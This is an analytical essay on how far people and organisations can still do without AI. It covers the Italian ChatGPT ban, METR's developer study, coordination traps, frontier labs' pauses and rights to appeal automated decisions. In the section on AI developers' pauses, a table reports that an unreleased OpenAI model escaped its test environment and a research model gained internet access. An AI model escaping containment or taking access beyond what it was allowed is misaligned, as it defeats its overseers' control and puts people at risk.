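Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there until 28 April. Two groups of researchers used this sudden interruption to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store software and work on it together.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the four days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the four days after it began. According to Bonabi and colleagues' account of the study, the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' work. Less experienced users produced more and better work without ChatGPT. However, users closed fewer "issues", the entries that record bugs and requests.

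Bonabi and colleagues compared developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal, who kept access to ChatGPT. Their sample of 88,022 users covered 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban relative to the other two countries. The researchers also found that less experienced developers benefited most from having ChatGPT, which conflicts with the earlier study.

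The difference in length could explain much of this. A programmer can spend a few days finishing work she has already planned and only run into trouble when she starts something new. Output on GitHub also varies a lot from week to week, so a comparison over a few days might well miss a change of 6%. Less experienced users may have saved time at first by not having to sort through ChatGPT's mistakes, then met problems they couldn't solve without it. Neither study tested this. Bonabi and colleagues measured output by counting new projects and changes to code, so their result doesn't show whether the extra work people did with ChatGPT was good.

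The effect was fairly small in absolute terms. Developers in Italy averaged about six of these contributions a week, and 6.4% of that is roughly one contribution every two and a half weeks. But this average includes people who never used ChatGPT, and those who depended on it may have lost far more. Some developers may have got around the ban by hiding their location or switching to another AI system, although Bonabi and colleagues concluded from their checks that this made little difference.

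Neither study can show that programmers had lost skill. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, and both studies compared the ban period with the weeks just before it, when people already had ChatGPT. The drop in output shows the effect of taking the tool away. It also shows that nearly all the work continued, so working without ChatGPT was an option most developers could use in 2023. A developer who now hands whole tasks to an AI system would probably lose much more output.

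The ban also provides evidence that AI can widen people's options. Developers in Italy took up 8.4% fewer unfamiliar programming languages during the ban, and they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more when access returned. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write a program in an unfamiliar language may not have learned the language, but she has done something she might not otherwise have attempted.

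Outages of major AI services could provide similar evidence about more recent tools. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that many websites rely on to stay online, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* that news coverage stressed how strongly workers had come to rely on AI. Such reports show that an outage is disruptive, but not how much work was left undone, because some people may have caught up the next day.

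If the benefits office's system failed for a day, the manager could count the claims decided that day and over the following week, check them for errors, and compare the figures with those of an office whose system stayed up. A normal total for the week would suggest that officers had waited for the system to return. They couldn't do that if it never came back, so coping with a short outage is poor evidence that the office could cancel its contract.

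### People who don't want to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble finding programmers who would work without AI (METR, 2026). Its experiment began in August 2025 with 57 experienced developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

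METR couldn't reliably measure how much AI helped because these developers and tasks were missing. Developers who had taken part in METR's earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, and new developers took 4% less, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were those AI would have helped most.

These developers' own explanations suggest that they can still program without AI. One had been avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Both seem to describe work they could do but found slow and unpleasant.

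METR paid $50 an hour, so the first developer would have earned $1,000 for doing a 20-hour task by hand, instead of $100 for doing it in two hours with AI. Money was therefore probably not the main obstacle. Someone who wants to finish a project may not accept any ordinary wage to spend ten times as long on it. But METR had paid $150 an hour in the earlier trial, and it believes the cut also contributed to the refusals. If so, some developers would have worked without AI for higher pay.

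The reward someone would want for working without AI could help separate unwillingness from inability. Suppose one officer would decide claims by hand for a week in return for an extra day off, while another would want a month off. Both could do it, but the second minds much more. A third officer who has forgotten how to assess a claim couldn't do it properly for any reward. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay to get more people to cooperate, which might show how many of those who refused would accept better terms.

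People who are unwilling to work without AI can still become unable to when time is short. A developer with ten hours left before a deadline can't finish a task that takes 20 hours without AI, however skilled she is. Working without AI is then only a formal option for her.

The refusals also suggest that offices shouldn't rely on volunteers to test how well they could manage without AI. The officers who volunteer are probably those most comfortable working without it, so the test would make the office look more resilient than it is.

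### Four days without a chatbot

Oh and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, asked ten heavy chatbot users to stop using chatbots for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer, a private English teacher and a DJ. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a chatbot, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

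Participants put some tasks off until the study was over, gave up on others, and lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor, decided her English didn't have to be perfect. Several were surprised by how long ordinary work took, and an English teacher adjusted her schedule or worked overtime.

Asking other people for help felt socially risky. One participant worried about looking like someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up, and Korean has a mocking slang term for such people. Yet some of those who did ask found people more helpful than chatbots. Chatbots may therefore have replaced conversations that people could still have had and that might have helped them more. If colleagues stop asking one another questions for long enough, though, they may no longer know whom to ask.

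Participants also valued some effects of working without AI. They understood their work better when they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and they felt that the results were theirs. With less time to spare, some thought harder about which tasks mattered. One researcher concluded that she didn't need to learn to program without AI, since programming wasn't her real job. She seems to have made a considered decision to depend on AI for something she doesn't value highly, which is hard to see as a loss of control.

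Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around chatbots, and argue against treating them as lost skill. That fits the overtime and the postponed tasks, but not everything the participants said. All of them thought chatbots had got in the way of learning or developing skills. One student's account describes deskilling, if she is right about what she can do. She said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT, doubted that she could, and had little wish to learn. She would have stayed out of the study if she had had a coding assignment that week.

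The study shows what kinds of difficulty can arise, but not how common they are. It had only ten participants, chosen for their dependence on chatbots, and relied on their own accounts. Participants knew that the chatbot would return on the fifth day, so it made sense to postpone work. They also gave it up while people around them kept using it, so they risked falling behind. In a general outage, everyone would slow down together, and a professor might extend the deadline.

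### Lost skill, reorganised work or preference

The clearest case of skilled workers forgetting how to do their jobs involves older software without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. Accountants had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This case is much closer to the benefits office than three months of colonoscopies or four days without a chatbot, because the accountants had years to forget.

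The table classifies each finding as lost skill, reorganised work or preference. Work counts as reorganised if people could still do the tasks but have arranged their time, staffing or standards assuming they will have AI.

| Finding | Most plausible reading | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without AI | Possibly lost skill, but reduced attention or different patients could explain it | A similar fall at centres that never had AI |
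| Norwegian doctors did about as well after losing AI as before | No lost skill detected | A decline in a larger trial where doctors relied on the software |
| Support agents kept some gains during outages | Skill gained | Gains that disappear in longer interruptions |
| Developers in Italy produced 6.4% less during the ban | Reorganised work | Output below its level before ChatGPT existed |
| METR's developers refused to work without AI or held back tasks | Mostly preference | Refusals that continue at much higher pay |
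| Chatbot users postponed work and lowered their standards | Reorganised work, with some preference | Work that stays undone in a longer withdrawal |
| A student had never coded without ChatGPT | Lost skill, in the sense of never acquiring it | Success when she tries it alone |
| Accountants forgot routine tasks | Lost skill | Evidence that they had never done those tasks by hand |

Reorganising work around an AI system can make the option of working without it as hard to use as losing skills can. Suppose the benefits system doubles the number of claims each officer can decide, from 30 a day to 60, and the office halves its staff. Ten years later, the remaining officers might still decide claims by hand as well as they ever did, but without the system they would get through only half of the claims that arrive each day. A refresher course would not help, because the office would need to hire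 and train enough officers to double its staff before it could cancel the contract.

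## Options that work only if others act too

If one benefits office wanted to go back to manual work, it could recruit the extra officers it needed from among those retired from other offices. If fifty offices tried this in the same year, there wouldn't be enough retired officers. Each office could therefore cancel its contract, but only if most of the others kept theirs.

Cohen described such a situation in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could pick it up, open the door and leave, but the door lets one person out and then shuts for good. As long as nobody tries, each person is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, yet at least nine of the ten will stay whatever happens. Cohen called this *collective unfreedom*, meaning that the members of a group can't all do what each could do alone. It comes in degrees,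 so a door that let five people out would leave the group less unfree.

Defenders of capitalism pointed out that a worker could leave the working class by opening a shop, and that some did. Cohen agreed, but replied that there was room for only a few shops, so most workers would remain workers however hard each of them tried.

Some philosophers find it odd to call a group unfree when every member is free. One possible answer, based on Pettit's idea of domination, is that each prisoner is unfree because her freedom to leave depends on the other nine choosing not to take the key.

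### When nobody can afford to leave first

Dependence on AI probably leads more often to the opposite problem, in which a whole group could leave together but no single member could leave without losing too much.

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to read scans and write up notes, and each is free to stop using it. If most of them stop, insurers will keep accepting notes in the old format and medical schools will keep teaching students to read scans unaided. A hospital that stops alone has to pay to reformat its notes and train its doctors, and it loses patients to nearby hospitals with shorter waits. Say a hospital that stops gains 2 if at least seven of the ten stop and loses 5 if fewer do, while a hospital that keeps the AI gets 0.

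In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. All ten hospitals keeping the AI is an equilibrium, because any hospital that gave it up alone would lose 5. All ten returning is also an equilibrium, because each gets 2 and would get 0 by going back to the AI. No mix of the two choices is stable. If four hospitals returned, each of them would do better by going back to the AI, and if eight did, the other two would do better by joining them.

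Every hospital prefers the equilibrium without AI, but they could stay in the one with AI indefinitely. Returning makes sense for a hospital only if it thinks there is at least a 5 in 7 chance (about 71%) that six or more of the other nine will return too. If it thinks each of them has a 60% chance of returning, independently of the rest, the chance that six or more return is only 48%, and returning would leave it worse off by 1.6 on average.

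An inspector who counted formal options would find ten in both equilibria, because every hospital always has the right to return to working without AI. If the government took away that right, the count would drop to zero, but hospitals that were all using AI already would carry on as before.

The count would also not show a gradual decline. As doctors get out of practice, the loss from returning alone might grow from 5 to 12. Even if returning together were still worth 2, each hospital would need to be 86% sure that enough others would return too. An inspector would learn more by recording how confident each hospital has to be and how many have to move together. Here seven hospitals have to move together, which is also the size of the smallest decisive coalition in Moon and Boudreaux's sense.

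If coordination is the only obstacle, removing it can be cheap. The hospitals could sign an agreement that takes effect only once seven have signed, so no hospital risks losing 5 by signing. Or a ministry could promise to cover the losses of any hospital that returns when too few others do. The ministry would need 30 in reserve, in case exactly six returned. But if the hospitals believed the promise, all ten would return and the ministry would pay nothing. Neither arrangement would help if the doctors could no longer read scans.

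*The partial adoption trap* (2026) models the same kind of problem in the other direction, where doctors decide whether to adopt AI. Adopting it properly isn't worthwhile for a doctor until enough others have done so, so many may adopt it only superficially. The paper proposes subsidising the first doctors to adopt it properly, with a payment that shrinks to zero as their number approaches the threshold. It also points out that ordinary adoption rates hide the problem. If every doctor adopts AI superficially, and superficial use is worth a tenth of proper use, the adoption rate is 100% but effective adoption is 10%. Similarly, a region where every hospital has an old manual procedure on file could look better prepared to do without AI than it is.

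### What people would pay for everyone to stop

The hospitals' gains and losses are invented, but economists have measured something similar for social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) asked more than 1,000 college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. It then asked how they would value everyone at their university deactivating, themselves included. Real money was at stake, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. On average, TikTok users wanted about $59 to deactivate alone but would have paid about $28 to have everyone deactivate.

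Being on TikTok with everyone else is worth $59 more to the average user than being off it alone, and having nobody on it is worth $28 more than that. A student who is off TikTok is therefore $87 better off if the others are off it too. If the researchers had asked only about quitting alone, TikTok would have seemed to make its users $59 better off. The hospitals fit the same pattern, since each would want 5 to be the only one to leave the AI but would pay 2 for all of them to leave.

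In the version published in 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the two platforms benefit students by the standard measure but harm them once the effects on non-users are included. They call this a *product market trap*, in which active users of a product would prefer it not to exist. These results are averages, though, and some students like the platforms. Going a month without an app may also feel different from living in a world without it.

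A company could use the same method to ask its programmers how much they would want to be paid to give up AI for four weeks, first alone and then along with all their colleagues. If they wanted $2,000 to stop alone and $1,900 to stop together, they would mostly value what the AI does for them. If they wanted $2,000 to stop alone but would pay $300 for everyone to stop, they would be using it largely to keep up with one another. The company would still have to test how well they work without AI, since they might ask for a high price either because they dislike coding by hand or because they have lost skill.

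Workers' answers would also depend on whether only their company or the whole industry stopped using AI. Programmers might want a lot of money to accept their company giving up AI, since it would lose customers to its competitors, but be happy for the whole industry to give it up. The answers would leave out everyone the company didn't ask. Benefits officers might gladly pay for their whole office to return to a slower pace, while claimants would wait twice as long for their money. Workers' willingness to pay for everyone to stop therefore doesn't show that society as a whole would be better off.

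Nobody appears to have tried this with AI. The developers METR studied showed how reluctant people can be to give up AI individually, but METR didn't offer to take it away from their competitors as well. Oh and colleagues' participants felt that using AI was unavoidable, as we would expect in a trap, but the study didn't put a price on it.

Two theoretical papers model such traps. In *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025), people choose how much effort to put into a shared project. They may stop making any effort even if AI improves their contributions only slightly, which can leave the group much worse off than if nobody had been allowed to use it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) adds the effect of habit. In that model, people who get used to AI for busywork also start using it for tasks such as writing poetry, where its spread makes everyone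 worse off. These models show how a trap could arise, but they aren't evidence that any real workplace is in one.

### Workers who have to keep up

Some employers have made using AI a condition of the job. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that he expected everyone to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who hadn't started using AI tools and had no good reason for it. These two examples don't show how common such mandates are.

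A mandate removes a formal option, but a memo usually makes the loss easy to detect. A rule like Shopify's on hiring has a less obvious effect. It lets a manager plan to work without AI, but makes it hard for her to get the extra staff she would need.

Competition between colleagues can have much the same effect without any rule. Suppose two officers compete for a bonus that depends on speed. If both work by hand, they keep their skills and each gets a payoff of 2. If both use AI, each gets 1. If only one uses it, she gets 3 and her colleague gets 0. Each officer does better by using AI whatever the other does, so both use it and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

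The hospitals need only agree to return, because once all of them have, none wants to reverse the decision. The officers could also agree to work by hand, but each would then gain by secretly using AI. Their manager would have to check that they keep the agreement, or stop paying them for speed.

### The AI developers' option to pause

In 2026, some of the companies building the most advanced AI said they were in a similar position. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that these companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition and the pursuit of profit stood in the way.

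According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its original safety policy to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, mainly on the grounds that the risk depends on what every developer does. Semafor quotes an executive who said it didn't make sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

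The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a July letter in which 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarizes the prevailing view that no company could risk slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He said limits on the pace of progress would require coordination between companies and, eventually, between countries.

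Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work on their own that year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in August, which OpenAI put at two weeks. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers another that ended on 1 October. Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November, when *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported it. The delay affected pretraining, the long first stage of building a model.

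| Company and date | What it stopped | Length | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its closed test environment |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November to January | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks (planned) | To improve security and alignment |

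So the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong. Anthropic's case also shows that counting pledges is a poor way to judge what a company can do. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but kept the right to do so, and it paused nine months later.

These pauses were short, however. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. The right to pause covers pauses of different lengths. The companies have shown that they can use the shortest ones, but none has tried stopping for a year.

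Short pauses may not be enough. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Even one year is more than eight times as long as Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that reducing the risk this far would probably require an international agreement. He thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

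The competitive effect of the pauses is hard to estimate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but doesn't give a figure. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, when continuing would have been risky for the company too. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, which makes it better evidence that a company can bear the competitive loss of stopping before something goes wrong. But OpenAI had just lost several weeks, so the delay probably hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than it would have in an ordinary year.

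Outsiders also have little way of checking Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule. The post accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay fell in a natural gap, when staff and computers were busy finishing models that Anthropic had already pretrained, in which case the company would have given up very little by waiting.

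Whether an agreement would last depends on what each company would prefer to do once its rivals had paused. If each would be content to pause too, they are like the hospitals, and a credible agreement might be enough. If each would prefer to race ahead, they are like the two officers and would need inspections and penalties. Their public statements don't show which case applies, because a company that intended to cheat would also say that it wanted everyone to slow down. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes would help in the second case, since they could check whether a company had stopped.

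The companies may not even have a formal option to pause together. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Each company is allowed to pause by itself, but agreeing to pause together might break the law, and we would miss this if we checked each company's rights separately.

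Competition law exists partly because such agreements can harm everyone else. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could easily absorb the fixed costs of the new rules while small ones couldn't. A joint slowdown could protect the public from accidents and the leading companies from new competitors. The companies' wish for a slowdown doesn't show that it would benefit anyone else, just as the officers' wish for a slower pace doesn't show that it would benefit the claimants.

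The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By early December, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. By then Amodei was asking Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic had adopted a similar wait on its own, but for only 14 days. A little like the two prices for TikTok, these two periods suggest how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic calls its 14 days an experiment and may have had other reasons to start small.

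## Rights to appeal, override and refuse: what the records show

A claimant can appeal against a refusal on her own, but she has to get through five steps. She has to learn of the decision, know that she may appeal, file the appeal, reach a reviewer who can judge it, and get a remedy while it is still useful.

Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, and 80% of people get through each of the five steps to a remedy. After the first step 800 people remain, then 640, 512, 410 and finally 328. An inspector who examined any single step would find that it worked for most people, but about two thirds of those with a good case would get nothing. The number who get a remedy would rise to 590 if 90% got through each step, and fall to 168 if 70% did.

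One weak step can keep remedies rare even when the other steps work well. If only 10% of those who know about the right file an appeal, and the other four steps stay at 80%, 41 of every 1,000 people get a remedy. Making the other four steps perfect would raise that to 100, while raising filing to 80% would bring it to 328. The real gain from more filing might be smaller, because people who file only when the form gets easier may also find the later steps harder.

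### What European law promises

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

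The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap, since most organisations can find a person to sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, narrowed the gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. Lenders used the agency's scores to decide whom to lend to. According to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, while the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

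The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it. In theory, that person doesn't need to know about the right or file a complaint, but somebody still has to notice a breach and act on it.

A right to an explanation can be hard to enforce, even after a court ruling. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency hadn't explained its assessment adequately, but heise online's *ECJ* reports that the agency still gave her no further information.

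In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the agency doesn't have to disclose the algorithm itself. If the agency claims business secrecy, an authority or a court weighs the competing interests. CK knew about her right, used it and won in court, but it still took a judgment from the EU's highest court to establish what the agency owed her, and few people would go that far over a €10 phone contract.

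Regulators have since begun to apply these rulings. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, describes an Austrian order of September 2025 that stops the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring one consumer for automated decisions without consent. The order protects only the person who complained, so everyone else with a score has to complain too or hope that the agency changes its general practice. A company could also turn away a customer who refuses consent, although the GDPR recognises consent only if it is freely given.

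It isn't certain how the SCHUFA ruling would apply to the benefits office, where the recommendation and the signature come from the same organisation. But if the test is how strongly the officers draw on the recommendation, the office's log becomes evidence. An office with 10,000 confirmations and no overrides would struggle to show that its officers had made the decisions.

### Two articles of the AI Act

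The EU's AI Act adds protection where an AI system is "high-risk", which includes systems public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. If a decision significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives them the right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation using the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

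In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the new timetable, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes a grace period for some existing systems.

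Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose date the EU didn't change, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns organisations not to assume a blanket extension. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. If a claimant asked for an explanation before then, the office might reply that its system isn't legally high-risk yet, and the wording would allow that reading too.

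### Denials that nobody appeals

American health insurers produce some of the most detailed records of how people use a right of appeal. Many treatments need an insurer's approval in advance, and a patient or doctor can appeal if the insurer refuses. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses the figures insurers report to the government.

The first row of the table covers Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, which is a public insurance programme mainly for older people. The figures for Medicare Advantage and for traditional Medicare, which the government runs, come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The last row, from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), covers insurance that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov. The denials in that row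 are refusals to pay for treatment the patient has already had.

| Type of insurance | Denials | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, advance approval, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, payment after treatment, 2024 | About 85 million | About 0.3% | About 34% |

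Insurers use AI to review some requests, but these figures don't separate out the denials that involved AI. Appeals were also rare before the current generation of AI, at 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019. The records can therefore show how people use a right of appeal in a partly automated system, but not how AI has changed that.

People appealed 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials and won about 93 of those appeals. The right to appeal looks valuable but goes mostly unused. If people had appealed the other 3.6 million denials and won at the same rate, insurers would have reversed another 2.9 million.

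That estimate is almost certainly too high, because people don't choose at random which denials to appeal. A doctor with little spare time will probably appeal the cases most likely to win, and the remaining cases may be weaker. Some patients who didn't appeal may have accepted another treatment that suited them. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. As KFF points out, the first request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied.

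But even if appeals against the unchallenged denials had succeeded much less often, at a rate of only 11%, they would have overturned about 400,000 denials, slightly more than the roughly 380,000 that people did overturn.

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose by half, from 7.5% to 11.5%, and more than 80% of appeals succeeded in every year. If the success rate had been 81% in 2019 and only half of the additional appeals had succeeded, the overall rate would have dropped to about 70%. The additional appeals were therefore probably about as strong as the earlier ones, unless insurers had also started to refuse better requests. This doesn't tell us much about the 88% of denials that still go unchallenged.

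Comparing insurers also suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. If people appealed only their best cases, the insurers with the lowest appeal rates should lose the largest share of appeals. Kaiser had the lowest rate, with 1.6% of its denials appealed, but it lost only 51% of those appeals, the lowest share of any large insurer. However, Kaiser is unusual in generally running its own hospitals, so its denials may differ from other insurers'.

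The HealthCare.gov figures need a different explanation, because few people appeal and most who do lose. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, although its counts work out at 63%. The right to appeal may be worth less there. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as missing information or a duplicate claim. A clinic can often correct such problems by submitting a new claim. Insurers may also be reluctant to reverse their own decisions.

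### Appeals to someone independent

People who lose an appeal to a HealthCare.gov insurer can take some kinds of dispute to an independent reviewer. In 2024 they did so at least 5,881 times, about 4% of the denials that insurers upheld on appeal and roughly seven for every 100,000 original denials. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 34% of people with marketplace insurance knew they had a right to an independent review.

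Telling everyone about the right would help, but perhaps not much. If only people who know about the right use it, the 4% who file are all among the 34% who know, so about 12% of informed people file. At that rate, independent appeals would triple if everyone knew, but about 88% of people would still not file. Some of them have no formal option because their type of dispute doesn't qualify.

Medicare Advantage avoids the problem by making the second appeal automatic. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer. This may also improve the first appeal, because a government inspector has suggested that insurers check more carefully when they know someone else will look at the case next. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials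 in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. Medicaid managed care and HealthCare.gov plans don't have automatic independent review, but they also serve different patients, which could also explain the gap.

(The 67% doesn't mean that appeals have become less successful since 2024, when 80.7% succeeded. The newer figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests.)

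The newer reports also make it hard to tell whether people are using their right to appeal. Insurers have to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number they received, so a company that reports 0% may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

### Not wanting help and not managing to get it

Appeal records don't show whether people who didn't appeal chose not to or couldn't manage it. A randomised trial can partly separate the two groups. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a trial with about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, but weren't receiving it.

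The researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups. One group received nothing. The second received a letter saying they probably qualified and giving a number to call to apply, usually followed by a reminder postcard. The third received almost the same letter, but their number led to a specialist who filled in the application with them, helped them collect documents, submitted it and dealt with follow-up questions.

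After nine months, 6% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11% of the second and 18% of the third. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, all three groups should have wanted food assistance about equally. So for every six people who enrolled unprompted, another 12 would enroll with a letter and some help. An official who looked only at the first group might have concluded that those 12 weren't interested.

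SNAP pays eligible older people about $1,500 a year on average, or roughly 15% of their household income. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think it more likely that people who didn't apply without help underestimated what they would get than that they didn't much want the benefit. Forgetfulness also seems to have mattered, since leaving out the reminder postcard cut the letter's effect by about a fifth.

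About 30% of people called the number in both the second and third groups, so the promise of help didn't attract more callers. The help itself made the difference by getting more people to apply. About 75% of applications succeeded in every group, which implies roughly 8, 15 and 24 applications per 100 people in the first, second and third groups.

The success rate held steady when help tripled the number of applicants, so the additional applicants had cases about as good as those of people who applied by themselves. The same could be true of patients who don't appeal an insurer's refusal. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers picked people who were likely to qualify, whereas an insurer has already looked at a patient's request and refused it. A trial that offered help with appeals to a random selection of refused patients would give much better evidence.

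The trial doesn't show why the other 82% of the third group didn't enroll. Some presumably didn't want to, some didn't qualify, and some may never have opened the letter. The 70% who didn't call appeared needier than those who did. Those who enrolled because of the letter or the help were healthier and had higher incomes than those who enrolled without either. Such help can therefore fail to reach the people who face the greatest obstacles.

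### Appeals drafted by AI

The specialists' help cost about $60 for each additional person enrolled. A chatbot could offer some of that help at any hour for much less. It can explain a refusal letter, find the deadline and draft an appeal. KFF expects AI tools to help both patients and doctors appeal denials.

There is some evidence that using AI to write a complaint can help it succeed. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin studied more than a million complaints that Americans made about financial companies. Use of AI to write them rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and complaints that were probably AI-written were more likely to win some relief. Differences between people who use chatbots and those who don't may explain part of this, but the researchers also ran controlled experiments, which suggested that clearer and more persuasive writing helped.

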